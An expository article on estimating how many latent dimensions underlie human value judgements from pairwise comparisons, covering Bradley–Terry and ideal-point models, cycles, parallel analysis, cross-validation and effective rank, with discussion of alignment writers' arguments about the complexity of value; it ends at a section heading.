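# Estimating the dimensionality of human values from pairwise comparisons

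## The question and the proposed test

A pairwise comparison is a question that shows a person two options and asks which is better or preferred. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone developed a scientific basis for measurement with such questions in 1927, and AI developers now collect the answers to train language models. Many comparisons concern taste or quality, but some depend on what people value. The answers to these may depend on a few underlying quantities, such as a concern for health and a concern for learning, or on hundreds. If the number is small, a modest set of answers from one person should predict most of that person's other answers.

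Suppose that a town has inherited money for one public project. A researcher asks a resident whether a clinic or a library would be the better use of it, and the resident picks the clinic. The researcher goes on to ask about the clinic and a fountain, then about the library and the fountain, and puts the same three questions to other residents. The answers form a table:

| | Clinic or library? | Clinic or fountain? | Library or fountain? |
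|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | clinic | clinic | library |
| Resident 2 | library | clinic | library |
| Resident 3 | clinic | clinic | fountain |

A statistical model can fit a table that has a 1 wherever a resident chose the first option in a pair and a 0 wherever the resident chose the second. Forty projects make 780 pairs, and few residents would compare them all, so the practical task is to predict the empty cells from the filled ones.

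### Utilities, dimensions and curves

Models usually do this by way of utility, the number a model gives an option, higher for options that people more often prefer. The standard link between utilities and answers is the Bradley–Terry model. It takes its name from a paper of 1952, though Zermelo had studied a similar model in 1929, as *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) notes. In this model the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the utility of A minus the utility of B, so that

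P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

Let the first resident's utilities be 1.6 for the clinic, 0.6 for the library and 0 for the fountain. The clinic leads the library by 1, so the resident has a 73% probability of choosing the clinic over the library. The clinic leads the fountain by 1.6, which raises the probability to 83%, and the library has a 65% probability of being chosen over the fountain. Adding 5 to all three utilities would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between utilities. Statisticians therefore fix the scale by convention, for instance by making the utilities sum to zero.

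So far the model has a separate utility for every project but doesn't explain why the clinic ranks above the library. A latent dimension can help explain this. It is an unobserved quantity on which options or people differ and which helps to predict choices. Suppose there are two, which the researcher labels health and learning. The clinic scores 2 on health and 0 on learning, the library scores 0 and 2, and the fountain scores 0 on both. If the first resident gives health a weight of 0.8 and learning a weight of 0.3, the weighted sums are exactly the utilities above. A resident with the two weights swapped would choose the clinic over the library only 27% of the time. The letter k stands for the number of latent dimensions in a model, here 2. For forty projects, the model needs two weights per resident instead of forty utilities. The table of utilities for residents and projects has rank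 2, where rank is the smallest number of factors whose weighted sums reproduce a table.

Real data do not show how many dimensions there are, so researchers look for k in two kinds of plot. A learning curve plots a model's accuracy on unseen comparisons against N, the number of comparisons used to fit it. With no data or prior knowledge, a model guesses and is right half the time. Accuracy then rises with N and eventually levels off. It cannot reach 100%, because people answer the same question differently on different occasions. In the example, if the first resident chose between the clinic and the library on 100 separate days, the model implies about 73 choices for the clinic. The best policy is to predict "clinic" every time, which would be wrong on the other 27 or so days. The highest accuracy any model could reach, called the noise ceiling, averages 74% over the three pairs in the example.

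A scree plot, by contrast, shows the variance carried by each successive dimension, from largest to smallest. If the leading dimensions of the residents' utilities carried 50%, 30%, 3%, 2% and 2% of the variance, the plot would drop steeply until the third dimension and then run almost flat. This bend is called an elbow, and a learning curve can have one too. However, the horizontal axis of a scree plot counts dimensions, while that of a learning curve counts comparisons, so relating an elbow in one to an elbow in the other requires a theory.

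### Three meanings of "dimensionality"

People who call human values low-dimensional or high-dimensional may mean any of three quantities, and the same town can score high on one and low on another.

One is the number of considerations that a single person weighs. The first resident may care about health, learning, beauty, quiet, fairness between districts and much else. The pairs of scores for the clinic and the library are vectors, which Muñoz (2024) describes in *12 Open Questions about Multidimensional Value* as an increasingly common tool in the philosophy of value. His first open question is how many dimensions of value there are, and he allows that the number might be infinite. He also asks whether traditional values such as knowledge and pleasure are single dimensions or umbrellas for many. Health, for example, could include length of life, freedom from pain and a sound mind. The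 count then depends on how finely one divides such values. It also depends on the options, since a model of the choices doesn't need three health dimensions if every project on the list raises all three in the same proportion.

Dimensionality can also mean the number of independent ways in which people differ, which can be smaller or larger than the number of considerations each person weighs. Suppose every resident of a town weighs the same twelve considerations and they all agree on ten of the weights. They disagree about the other two, health and learning, but anyone who gives more weight to health gives correspondingly less to learning. One number per resident is then enough to describe how they differ. If they agreed on all twelve weights, there would be no dimensions of difference. If instead a town had a hundred residents who each cared about a different cause and nothing else, each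 resident would weigh one consideration, but describing their differences would take about a hundred dimensions.

The last quantity is description length, the amount of information needed to specify something in full. A single dimension can have a very long description. Health takes up one column in the researcher's table, and a score of 2 for the clinic takes up a few bits, but the researcher had to know what health is to assign that score. A computer assigning the scores without consulting anyone would need a rule that settled whether a month of life in a coma counts, how to compare a cured child with ten relieved backaches, and many other cases that nobody has listed. Computer scientists measure description length with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* defines its subject as the claim that human values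 have high Kolmogorov complexity and can't be summed up in a few simple rules.

### A bottleneck and an elbow

The proposal to measure dimensionality with a learning curve comes from a short post on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI. Gunnar Zarncke, a software engineer, published the post, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, on 23 January 2026. He begins by saying that alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values, would be much harder and perhaps impossible if those values were coherent, explicit, stable and high-dimensional.

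Zarncke argues that people's values are learnable only because evolution compressed motivation into a small number of channels that each carry little information. He says this compression served evolution because it let tiny genetic changes alter behaviour locally. He doesn't specify the channels, but he has in mind the "steering system" in Steven Byrnes's work, a model in which brainstem circuits supply the signals that steer the rest of the brain. The mechanism could be complex even if the channels are few, and Zarncke cites Byrnes's estimate that the steering system would take thousands of lines of pseudocode. In the town example, residents might talk about their projects in a hundred different ways while some ten internal signals decided what they chose.

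Zarncke also expects human values to be inconsistent because they result from lossy compression, which discards detail to save space. He thinks the same compression makes the remaining signal small enough to learn, whereas other writers on AI have taken the inconsistency as a reason to think alignment is difficult.

The argument for learnability rests on a formula from inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm infers from an agent's behaviour what the agent is trying to achieve. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the expert's reward as a weighted sum of k known features. Their leading example is driving, where the features might include whether the car has just hit another and whether it is in the middle lane. The algorithm watches the expert, estimates how much of each feature the expert's behaviour accumulates over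 time, and searches for a way of acting that accumulates about the same. Abbeel and Ng proved that to come within ε of the expert's performance, with probability at least 1 − δ, it suffices to observe

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

trajectories, that is, recorded runs of behaviour. The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the expert looks: 0.9 corresponds to a horizon of about ten steps and 0.99 to about a hundred. The bound grows slightly faster than k, since errors add up across features and each one needs a closer estimate when there are many.

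Zarncke set ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05 and applied the formula to k = 10 and k = 1,000 features. Over the longer horizon, it gives about 120 million trajectories for ten features and about 21 billion for a thousand, which he describes as a reduction by a factor of about 200. He considers the larger number hopeless and the smaller one possibly within reach. He does not claim that this makes alignment easy, because someone must still collect many trajectories and map the structure of the bottleneck. He also does not extend the thesis to AI systems. Evolution did not shape them, and if they lack a bottleneck, inferring their values may be harder than inferring people's.

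Zarncke proposes a separate test for pairwise comparisons, since they are not trajectories. He argues that if values have k dimensions, the returns to asking more value questions should diminish once the number of questions, N, reaches somewhere between the order of k log k and the order of k². For k of about 10, he expects an elbow in the learning curve at about 150 comparisons. The two expressions equal about 23 and 100 for k = 10, but "the order of" allows each to be multiplied by an unspecified constant. The post does not derive either expression or the figure of 150.

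The post opens with the disclaimer "Confident in the direction, not confident in the numbers," and its author adds that he had spent a few hours on the matter. It would be unfair to treat his figure of 150 as a calibrated forecast. But he does make a definite claim about the direction, which is that k is small and that predictions should therefore stop improving quickly. One commenter made a related guess about the scree plot, that fewer than ten principal components would account for a very large part of the variance in how people rank actions.

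### The case for many values

The best-known argument on the other side also comes from evolution. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, asks why people do not simply want as many descendants as possible, given that natural selection favors nothing else. His answer is that "one pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire" because animals learned from reward for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. No gene could make such an animal understand that fat eaten in autumn keeps it alive through the winter, but genes could build a brain that enjoyed fat. Animals therefore evolved separate rewards for eating, building nests, scaring off competitors, helping siblings and forming alliances. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the rewards they already had.

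The thousand is a figure of speech, and Yudkowsky offers no count, but his mechanism predicts many separate motives where Zarncke's predicts few. In a later essay, *Value is Fragile*, he discusses dimensions explicitly and argues that there is more than one whose loss alone would make the future worthless. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks the dislike of repetition, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. If he is right, a dimension can be very important and still have little influence on everyday choices. No resident of the town has to choose between a library and endless repetition of one experience, so a dislike of repetition might barely show in the table of answers.

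Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an encyclopaedia article that Yudkowsky and other editors last updated in 2016, bases the case on description length. It reproduces the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures value for their own sake, including life, health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, novelty and a good reputation. The article argues that these do not reduce to one another. Someone who cared only about happiness would often favour freedom too, because a little more freedom often makes people a little happier. With enough power, though, the same person would abandon freedom and fill the world with contented brains. The article also argues that no single item has a short definition. An AI system asked to secure worthwhile happiness might offer a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre. If that were ruled out, it might offer a person in a simulated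 world, and each correction would add a fact that the earlier ones did not contain.

Frankena's list has eighteen entries, which is much nearer to Zarncke's ten than to his thousand. One could accept all of Arbital's argument, with eighteen values that each take volumes to define, and still expect a learning curve to bend early, but it is harder to accept both the thousand shards and the bottleneck. A commenter on *The Big Picture of Alignment*, a recorded talk, raised this tension before Zarncke's post. The commenter described an argument that the human genome is too small to hold more than tens or hundreds of generators of values, each about as complex as a crude face detector, and asked whether that contradicts the complexity of value. *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls complexity and fragility the traditional argument for thinking alignment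 is hard, and its title treats both as matters of degree.

### What the test would have to establish

Any learning curve flattens as it nears its noise ceiling, so a flattening curve would not be enough to confirm Zarncke's thesis. The researcher would also have to locate the ceiling, for instance by asking the same resident some of the questions twice, and show that the position of the elbow depends on k. Zarncke's expressions can be used to check this. If ten dimensions give an elbow at 150 comparisons, the same scaling puts the elbow for twenty dimensions between about 390 and 600. For a thousand dimensions, the unscaled expressions give values from about 6,900 to a million, so a resident with a thousand shards of desire should still be growing more predictable long after the 150th answer.

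The post does not specify who gives the answers, which also matters. A model with no prior data must learn from one resident's 150 answers both what the dimensions are and how that resident weighs them. A model already trained on the answers of a thousand neighbours can predict that residents usually prefer clinics to fountains, and only has to estimate where the new resident falls among the others. Its curve reflects how many ways residents differ from one another, whereas Zarncke's bottleneck concerns how many signals operate within each resident.

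The options must also differ in enough ways. If the forty projects were all clinics that differed only in number of beds, the learning curve would bend after a handful of questions, no matter how many things the residents cared about.

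## What pairwise choices can reveal about dimension

No number of answers from one resident can show by themselves how many considerations the resident weighed. Suppose a resident compares all forty projects in pairs and is consistent, so that whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Let each project's utility be the number of projects it beat. The favourite gets 39, the next one 38, and so on down to 0, and in every pair the resident chose the project with the higher utility. This is true whether the resident weighed twelve considerations or looked only at how many jobs each project would create.

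A resident whose answers vary from day to day still fits on one scale if, for any three projects A, B and C, the log-odds of choosing A over C equal those of choosing A over B plus those of choosing B over C. One Bradley–Terry utility per project then reproduces the choice probabilities for all 780 pairs. To detect a second dimension, a researcher needs descriptions of the projects, answers from other residents, or choices that run in cycles.

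### Describing the options

The simplest model that uses descriptions is the weighted sum of features from the town example,

u(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ(x) lists the scores of project x on k described features and w lists the resident's weights. The dot is an instruction to multiply each score by its weight and add the results. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing A over B are then w · (φ(A) − φ(B)).

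Fixed scores rule out some rankings, so one person's ranking can test whether a given number of features is enough. Four projects can be ranked in 24 orders. With two features, each of the six pairs of projects has a line of weights along which the resident is indifferent. These six lines pass through one point and divide the plane of possible weights into 12 sectors, one for each order the model allows. A resident whose order is not among the 12 must be using something besides those two features, or combining them in some way other than adding. The number of features needed also depends on how the researcher describes the projects. One feature would be enough if it exactly matched the resident's overall judgement.

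A weighted sum also implies that if some of a feature is good, more of it is better, which is wrong for many features, such as the size of a library. The ideal-point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced in 1950, gives each person a point p in the same space as the options and lets utility fall with distance from it:

u(x) = −‖x − p‖².

Suppose the library could have 2, 5 or 9 rooms. A resident whose ideal is 6 rooms ranks these sizes 5, 9, 2, and a resident whose ideal is 3 rooms ranks them 2, 5, 9. Coombs pictured each ranking as the line of sizes folded at the person's ideal point, and he called recovering the line from many such rankings "unfolding". The model also works with several dimensions. *As you like it* (Massimino and Davenport, 2018) explains that each answer places the ideal point on one side of a flat boundary halfway between the two options, and further answers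 narrow down its location.

Massimino and Davenport stress that this model differs from a weighted sum, since no weight on size can make the middle library the favourite. But the two are close relatives. Multiplying out the square gives

u(x) = 2p · x − ‖x‖² − ‖p‖²,

and the last term is the same for every option, so it has no effect on choices. What remains is a weighted sum of the k coordinates and one extra feature, the squared length ‖x‖², to which everyone gives the same weight. If residents differed only in their ideal number of rooms, a researcher who fitted ideal points would report one dimension, and a researcher who fitted weighted sums would report two.

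### Comparing people

When the options have no descriptions, researchers can use differences between people instead. In the table of utilities, a single resident's row has rank 1, but a thousand rows could have any rank up to forty. A rank of 2 would show two dimensions, and researchers don't have to know beforehand what they are.

The researcher also cannot tell from the table alone which axes are the right ones. In the town example, another researcher might use the sum of health and learning as one axis and health minus learning as the other. The clinic, with its 2 on health and 0 on learning, then scores 2 and 2, the library 2 and −2, and the fountain 0 and 0. The first resident's weights change from 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.55 and 0.25, which give the same utilities as before: 1.6, 0.6 and 0. The weights of the resident with the swapped weights become 0.55 and −0.25. Because both descriptions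 give each resident the same utilities, no set of answers could favour one over the other.

In general, let W hold the residents' weights and Φ the projects' scores, so that the table of utilities is WΦᵀ. For any invertible k × k matrix R, meaning one whose effect another matrix can undo,

WΦᵀ = (WR)(R⁻¹Φᵀ).

The data therefore determine how many dimensions there are and the space they span, but not the axes of that space. Factor analysts choose the axes by convention, a step they call rotation. One common convention favours axes where each option scores high on a few and near zero on the rest. Muñoz raises a simple version of this problem as an open question. If one model halves every option's value on a dimension and doubles that dimension's weight, is there any fact about whether it or the original is correct? For Zarncke's thesis, this means that even if ten signals in the brain produced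 a table of choices, the ten factors found in it need not match those signals one to one. Each factor could be a mixture of several signals.

The number of dimensions can be determined reliably only if the data contain more than rankings. Two residents with utilities of 1, 2 and 3 and of 2, 4 and 6 for the same three projects make a table of rank 1. Squaring the second resident's utilities gives 4, 16 and 36, which keeps the projects in the same order but raises the rank to 2. In the terms of Hedden and Nebel's *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (2024), rankings measure utility on an ordinal scale, which records only order, whereas an interval scale also fixes the ratios between differences. The residents' inconsistency helps here because if a resident picks the clinic over the library on 73 days in 100, and over the fountain on 83, those frequencies show how far apart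 the three projects are, while perfectly consistent choices would show only their order.

The number of answers each person must give depends on how many people take part. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) studies an ideal-point model in which the researcher knows the options' k features and everyone shares a metric, a matrix that sets how much each feature and each pair of features counts towards distance. Finding the metric and one person's ideal point from that person alone takes at least k + k(k + 1)/2 measurements, or 65 for ten features. With a hundred people, the minimum falls to fewer than 11 each on average, because the measurements needed for the metric are spread across all of them. Each measurement is an exact difference between two squared distances, so a researcher who learns only which option each person preferred would need more answers.

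Asking many people only a few questions each doesn't work, though. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) proves that when options have k features, k or fewer answers per person reveal nothing about the metric, even with infinitely many people. Each person adds k unknown coordinates, and some choice of those coordinates will fit the answers whatever the metric is. With ten features, ten answers each from a million people can't show whether they attend to all ten or almost entirely to one. The theorem assumes that the options are scattered without any special pattern. If they fall into groups that each vary in only a few directions, the paper shows how to recover the metric from fewer answers per person.

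### How many dimensions any set of rankings needs

The number of people and options in a study limits how many dimensions it can find. Bogomolnaia and Laslier (2004) proved in *Euclidean preferences* that an ideal-point model needs at most min(I, A − 1) dimensions to represent any rankings of A options by I people, and that some sets of rankings do not fit in fewer.

A − 1 dimensions are enough to represent any set of rankings of A options. Three options at the corners of a triangle allow all six orders, depending on where a person's ideal point lies, and A options at the corners of a simplex, the equivalent figure in A − 1 dimensions, allow every order. One dimension per person is also enough, because the options can be arranged in each person's order along a separate axis, with that person's ideal point far beyond the preferred end.

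Zeitlin and Coupette (2026) point out in *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms* that the counterexamples showing fewer dimensions can fail involve people who are indifferent between some options. Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre report in *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* that when every ranking is strict, the number of dimensions needed is either min(I − 1, A − 1) or min(I, A − 1), depending on I and A. The uncertainty is therefore at most one dimension. Here I is the number of distinct rankings, not the number of people, because people with identical rankings can share an ideal point.

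The town's first three residents fit on a line, with the clinic between the library and the fountain. Two of them rank the fountain last and one ranks the library last. If a fourth resident ranks the clinic last, each of the three options is ranked last by someone. The residents then need two dimensions instead of one, because on a line only the two options at the ends can be farthest from any resident.

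A low estimate from a small study is therefore weak evidence that people's values have few dimensions. Three dimensions are always enough to represent three residents' rankings of forty projects, or a thousand residents' rankings of four projects, even if each resident weighs a hundred considerations. To detect a thousand dimensions, a study would need at least about a thousand people with different rankings and about a thousand options.

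With many options, by contrast, a low number is a strong claim. Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová (2022), in *Euclidean preferences in the plane under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms*, give a formula, which Bennett and Hays found in 1960, for the largest number of different rankings that an ideal-point model with d dimensions allows:

|s(A, A)| + |s(A, A − 1)| + … + |s(A, A − d)|,

where the terms are Stirling numbers of the first kind, a standard family of counting numbers. For four options in a plane the sum is 1 + 6 + 11 = 18, out of 24 possible rankings, so two dimensions exclude very little. For forty options it is about 295,000, out of roughly 8 × 10⁴⁷. If a thousand residents' rankings of forty projects all fitted in a plane, it would be a remarkable discovery.

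Real rankings would fit only approximately, and an approximate fit is less remarkable. Thorburn and colleagues calculated that when d is much smaller than both I and A, almost all randomly generated sets of rankings have no exact fit. They also showed that in some cases a new random ranking and the nearest ranking the fitted model allows must disagree on at least 7% of pairs on average. The true error could be much larger. Even so, a researcher cannot take a decent fit as evidence of few dimensions without knowing how well the same model fits scrambled data. Some statistical tests for the number of dimensions make this comparison.

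### Choices that run in cycles

A single person can reveal more than one dimension without any description of the options by choosing in a cycle. A resident who prefers the clinic to the library, the library to the fountain and the fountain to the clinic does not fit on any one scale. A simple rule can produce such preferences. Suppose the resident ranks the projects on health, learning and beauty, and in each pair chooses the project that wins on at least two of the three. The library would be an ugly building with warm rooms, and the fountain would carry an illustrated history of the town:

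| | Health | Learning | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Library | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Fountain | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

The clinic beats the library on health and beauty, the library beats the fountain on health and learning, and the fountain beats the clinic on learning and beauty. Condorcet found the same kind of cycle in elections in the eighteenth century. Hedden and Nebel recommend the analogy with voting for multidimensional concepts in general, treating each dimension as a voter. The cycle comes from the majority rule, not from the attributes. If the resident scored each project on each attribute and added the scores with fixed weights, the order would be consistent.

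Models that allow cycles describe pairs of options directly. Let M(A, B) be the log-odds of choosing A over B. Because M(B, A) = −M(A, B), mathematicians call the table M skew-symmetric. Any such table has the form

M(A, B) = Σᵣ [aᵣ(A) bᵣ(B) − bᵣ(A) aᵣ(B)],

where each option has one or more pairs of hidden scores, aᵣ and bᵣ, and the rank of the table is twice the smallest number of pairs that will do. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case with one pair of scores in which b equals 1 for every option, which leaves a(A) − a(B). Its table has a rank of at most 2.

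A rank above 2 therefore proves that no Bradley–Terry scale fits exactly, but it doesn't prove that there is a cycle. If a resident ranks four projects consistently and chooses the better one in every pair with 73% probability, no matter how far apart the two are, the table has rank 4 but no cycle. A rank of 2 doesn't rule out cycles either. A table for three options can't have a higher rank, yet the resident who counts attributes has a cycle among three. To find cycles, a researcher has to check the choices directly.

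Some cycles will occur by chance. The first resident's utilities of 1.6, 0.6 and 0 lie on a single scale, yet under the Bradley–Terry model, independent answers to the three questions would form a cycle about 16% of the time, split equally between the two possible directions. If the researcher repeats the questions and cycles in one direction are clearly more common, that would be evidence of a genuine cycle. The same check works on a language model's choices.

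### Values without a common scale

If people's values share no common measure, they might have little to go on besides counting attributes when they choose a public project. In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, Walasek and Brown (2023) argue that people compare options only with respect to a "covering value" that suits the context, and that there is no universal scale, such as utility or happiness, on which they weigh everything. In their example, a university must choose between two job candidates. One has an h-index, a measure of citations, of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10, while the other has 40 and 7. If research and teaching are separate covering values, nothing settles whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching. The selectors can decide on research alone or teaching alone, or count the values on which each candidate wins, which can produce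 cycles once there are three values. If no covering value applies, they have to choose at random.

Walasek and Brown acknowledge that it is hard to prove that no common scale exists, so they offer indirect evidence, collecting findings that would be puzzling if one did. For instance, Vlaev and colleagues found in 2011 that how much people pay for pain relief depends strongly on how much money they have available. In other experiments, adding a third option changes people's preference between the first two. Most models explain this by letting the extra option change how much weight people give to different features. Walasek and Brown object that a true common currency would hold those weights fixed, and they suggest that the covering value changes instead. They expect the effect to disappear if an experimenter tells people to judge two smartphones by battery life, but they offer this only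 as a thought experiment. Until someone runs it, shifting weights and shifting covering values explain the changes in preference about equally well.

Modeling values as vectors is compatible with either view, because lists of numbers have no order without a rule for comparing them. In Muñoz's example, coffee has the value (10, 5) and tea has (5, 10). A rule that adds the numbers makes them equal. A lexical rule, which looks at the second number only to break a tie on the first, puts coffee ahead. A dominance rule, which ranks one option above another only if it is at least as good on every dimension, ranks neither above the other. Hedden and Nebel note that some philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang, conclude from the many dimensions of value that some pairs of options have no ranking. Others, including Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin, conclude that betterness can be cyclical.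 Hedden and Nebel argue that overall comparisons are possible, despite a theorem that seems to rule them out when dimensions have different types of scale.

A practical reply to all of this is that forced choices yield a scale anyway. The resident can't answer "these cannot be compared" in a pairwise comparison, so they pick something, and as long as the choices contain no cycles, there are utilities that reproduce them. Walasek and Brown accept that economists can describe people "as if" they maximised utility to the extent that their choices are consistent.

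The reply is correct, but the resulting scale can hide the difference between options that are incomparable and options that are equally good. A resident who finds the clinic and the library incomparable and picks at random will choose each about half the time. The Bradley–Terry model then gives them equal utilities, just as it would if the resident found them equally good. Small improvements could distinguish the two cases. If the projects are equally good, adding a bench to the library should make the resident favor it. If they are incomparable, the bench may make no difference, which philosophers call insensitivity to sweetening. The resident would then keep choosing the library about half the time over a range of improvements, whereas the Bradley–Terry model predicts that this share rises steadily with the library's utility.

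Shifting covering values can also look like noise. A resident who judges by health on 73% of days and by learning on the rest chooses the clinic over the library as often as the first resident does. But this resident's answers within a single day all follow the same criterion, so a researcher who asked several questions a day could find two dimensions within one person.

Incomparability would also affect the learning curve. If people answer at random whenever two of their values conflict, those answers lower the noise ceiling. The curve could then flatten early even for someone with hundreds of values, because more questions would not help predict the random choices.

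## Methods for estimating the number of dimensions

With answers from many residents, a researcher can estimate k by fitting a model with one dimension, then one with two, then one with three, and choosing among them. The answers go into a table like the one in the town example, with a row for each resident, a column for each pair of projects and many empty cells. Chen and Li (2020), in *Determining the Number of Factors in High-dimensional Generalised Latent Factor Models*, use a model from psychological testing that suits such a table:

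log-odds that resident i chooses the first option in pair j = dⱼ + aⱼ · fᵢ

Here fᵢ lists the k weights of resident i, aⱼ lists the k scores of pair j, and dⱼ is a constant shared by all residents. For the clinic and the library, aⱼ would be the clinic's scores on health and learning minus the library's. Because dⱼ accounts for what the residents agree on, k is only the number of ways in which they differ. A model without this constant may need one more dimension.

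A computer can fit the model by starting from arbitrary scores and finding the weights that make each resident's answers most probable. It then holds the weights fixed while it improves the scores, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. The best fit can't get worse as k grows, since a model with three dimensions can set the third to zero and do as well as a model with two. With enough dimensions, the model will reproduce every answer, including those the residents would change if asked again. The researcher therefore needs a rule for when to stop adding dimensions.

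### Elbows and scrambled tables

Some rules use the singular values of the table. Any table of numbers is a sum of rank-1 layers, each a column of weights times a row of scores. A singular value measures the size of one layer, and its square is proportional to the variance the layer accounts for. In 1966 the psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced the scree plot and proposed keeping the dimensions before its elbow.

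Cattell's rule relies on real dimensions carrying much more variance than noise. If successive dimensions carry 30%, 21%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 5% of the variance, each about 0.7 times the one before, there is no elbow, and two researchers could defend quite different values of k. Noise alone also produces a downward slope. In a table of random noise with a thousand rows and forty columns, the largest dimension carries more than twice the variance of the smallest. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, calls the elbow a subjective rule that the user's judgement may bias.

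Parallel analysis, which Horn proposed in 1965, replaces the judgement with a comparison against random data. In the version that Buja and Eyuboglu introduced in 1992, the researcher shuffles the entries within each column. Each pair of projects keeps its share of votes for the first option, but the answers in a row no longer come from one resident. The researcher computes the singular values of the shuffled table, then repeats the shuffle and the computation several times. The first dimension is kept if the real table's largest singular value exceeds the largest values from the shuffled tables. The researcher then compares the second-largest values, and so on until a dimension fails. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017), by Dobriban and Owen, gives 19 shuffles as the default and requires the real value to exceed all the shuffled ones. In a table of pure noise, the first dimension would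 pass this test 1 time in 20.

Parallel analysis did well in practice for decades before anyone proved that it worked. Dobriban cites a 2005 comparison of 20 methods in which it and its variants performed best. His proof treats the table as a low-rank signal plus noise. Shuffling breaks up the signal but leaves the noise statistically unchanged, so the shuffled tables show how large the singular values would be from noise alone. The proof requires that the table have many columns and that each dimension affect more than a few of them. Even then, parallel analysis finds only the dimensions that clearly exceed the noise. It would probably miss Yudkowsky's dislike of endless repetition, which would affect hardly any everyday choices.

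A strong dimension can also hide a weak one, which statisticians call shadowing. Shuffling doesn't remove the variance that a strong dimension adds to each column. This inflates the shuffled tables' singular values, so a weak dimension no longer exceeds them. *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020) simulated tables with one strong and one weak dimension. Both standard parallel analysis and a variant that randomly flips the signs of entries found only the strong one, but they found both when both were strong. Dobriban and Owen proposed removing each dimension that passes before testing the next. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) reports that shadowing still affects the improved versions. If the residents differ mostly along one political axis, parallel analysis may therefore detect few other dimensions.

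### Predicting hidden answers

Cross-validation compares values of k by how well the fitted models predict hidden answers. For each k, the researcher splits the filled cells at random into ten equal parts. Each of ten rounds hides a different part, fits a model to the rest, and records the log probability the model gives each hidden answer. The researcher then picks the k with the highest average. The hidden cells should be scattered through the table, because a resident's weights can't be estimated if their whole row is missing. *Noisy Matrix Completion under Informative Missingness* (2026) describes cross-validation as a practical way to set the number of dimensions, but proposes a quicker criterion because cross-validation takes so much computation.

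This rule finds the k that predicts best with the data at hand, which may be smaller than the true number of dimensions. Each extra dimension requires estimating more weights and scores, and if the dimension is weak, errors in those estimates can reduce accuracy by more than the dimension improves it. For example, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models which of two goals a trained artificial agent will pursue in a setting where objects are known to have ten features. The model's error falls until k reaches 8 and then stays flat, so someone who didn't know the true number might have reported eight. The bend at k = 8 is like an elbow in a scree plot and is different from a bend in a learning curve.

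Information criteria avoid repeated fitting by adding a penalty for complexity. They start from the deviance, which is −2 times the logarithm of the probability the model gives to all the observed answers, so that lower is better. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2 for every fitted number. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds the logarithm of the number of answers for every fitted number, which is much stricter in a large table. Chen and Li warn that neither may suit this problem, because the number of weights to fit grows with every new person. Their own criterion, called JIC, adds

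k × M × log(n / M),

where n is the number of answers and M is the number of people or the number of questions, whichever is larger. They proved that JIC picks the right k as both numbers grow, provided that every dimension is strong enough compared with the noise.

JIC can overestimate the number of dimensions in smaller tables. Chen and Li simulated yes-or-no answers that depended on three dimensions and used JIC to select a number from one to five. With 100 people and 100 questions, the estimate was too high in 47 of 100 runs, even though no answers were missing and the three dimensions were equally strong. With 400 people and 400 questions, it was correct in every run.

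### Penalties on size and effective rank

A researcher can also penalise the table of utilities directly instead of trying each k in turn. Finding the best table of a given rank is computationally hard, so *Preference Completion* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) limits the table's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (Negahban, Oh and colleagues, 2017) uses a penalty based on the same norm. Such a penalty tends to push small singular values to zero, and the researcher can count those that remain.

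The nuclear norm works well for prediction but is a poor measure of k, because it mixes the number of dimensions with their size. A table with singular values of 6, 3 and 1 has the same nuclear norm as a table with a single nonzero singular value of 10. Doubling every utility, which represents residents choosing more consistently, doubles the norm without changing the rank. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their limit depends on both the rank and the size of the entries. The number of dimensions that remain also depends on how strict the limit is, and the limit that predicts best may not leave the right number.

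Effective rank summarises all the singular values in one number, which need not be whole. In 2007 Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, defined it by dividing each singular value by their sum, so that the results p₁, p₂, … add up to 1, and taking the exponential of their entropy:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

For singular values of 6, 3 and 1, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The three terms of the entropy are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23. They add up to 0.90, and exp(0.90) is about 2.5. Roy and Vetterli proved that the result lies between 1 and the rank. It equals the rank only when all the nonzero singular values are equal, so three equal values would give 3.

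Effective rank measures how evenly the table spreads over its dimensions, but it doesn't separate real dimensions from noise. Suppose that noise adds 37 more singular values of 0.2 each to the three above. The smallest real value is five times as large as any of them, and a scree plot would show a clear break, but the effective rank rises from 2.5 to about 15. The effective rank also depends on the formula. Using shares of variance, which depend on the squares of the singular values, would give 1.8 instead of 2.5 for the original three. Effective ranks from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same formula and had similar amounts of noise.

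### A test with triplets

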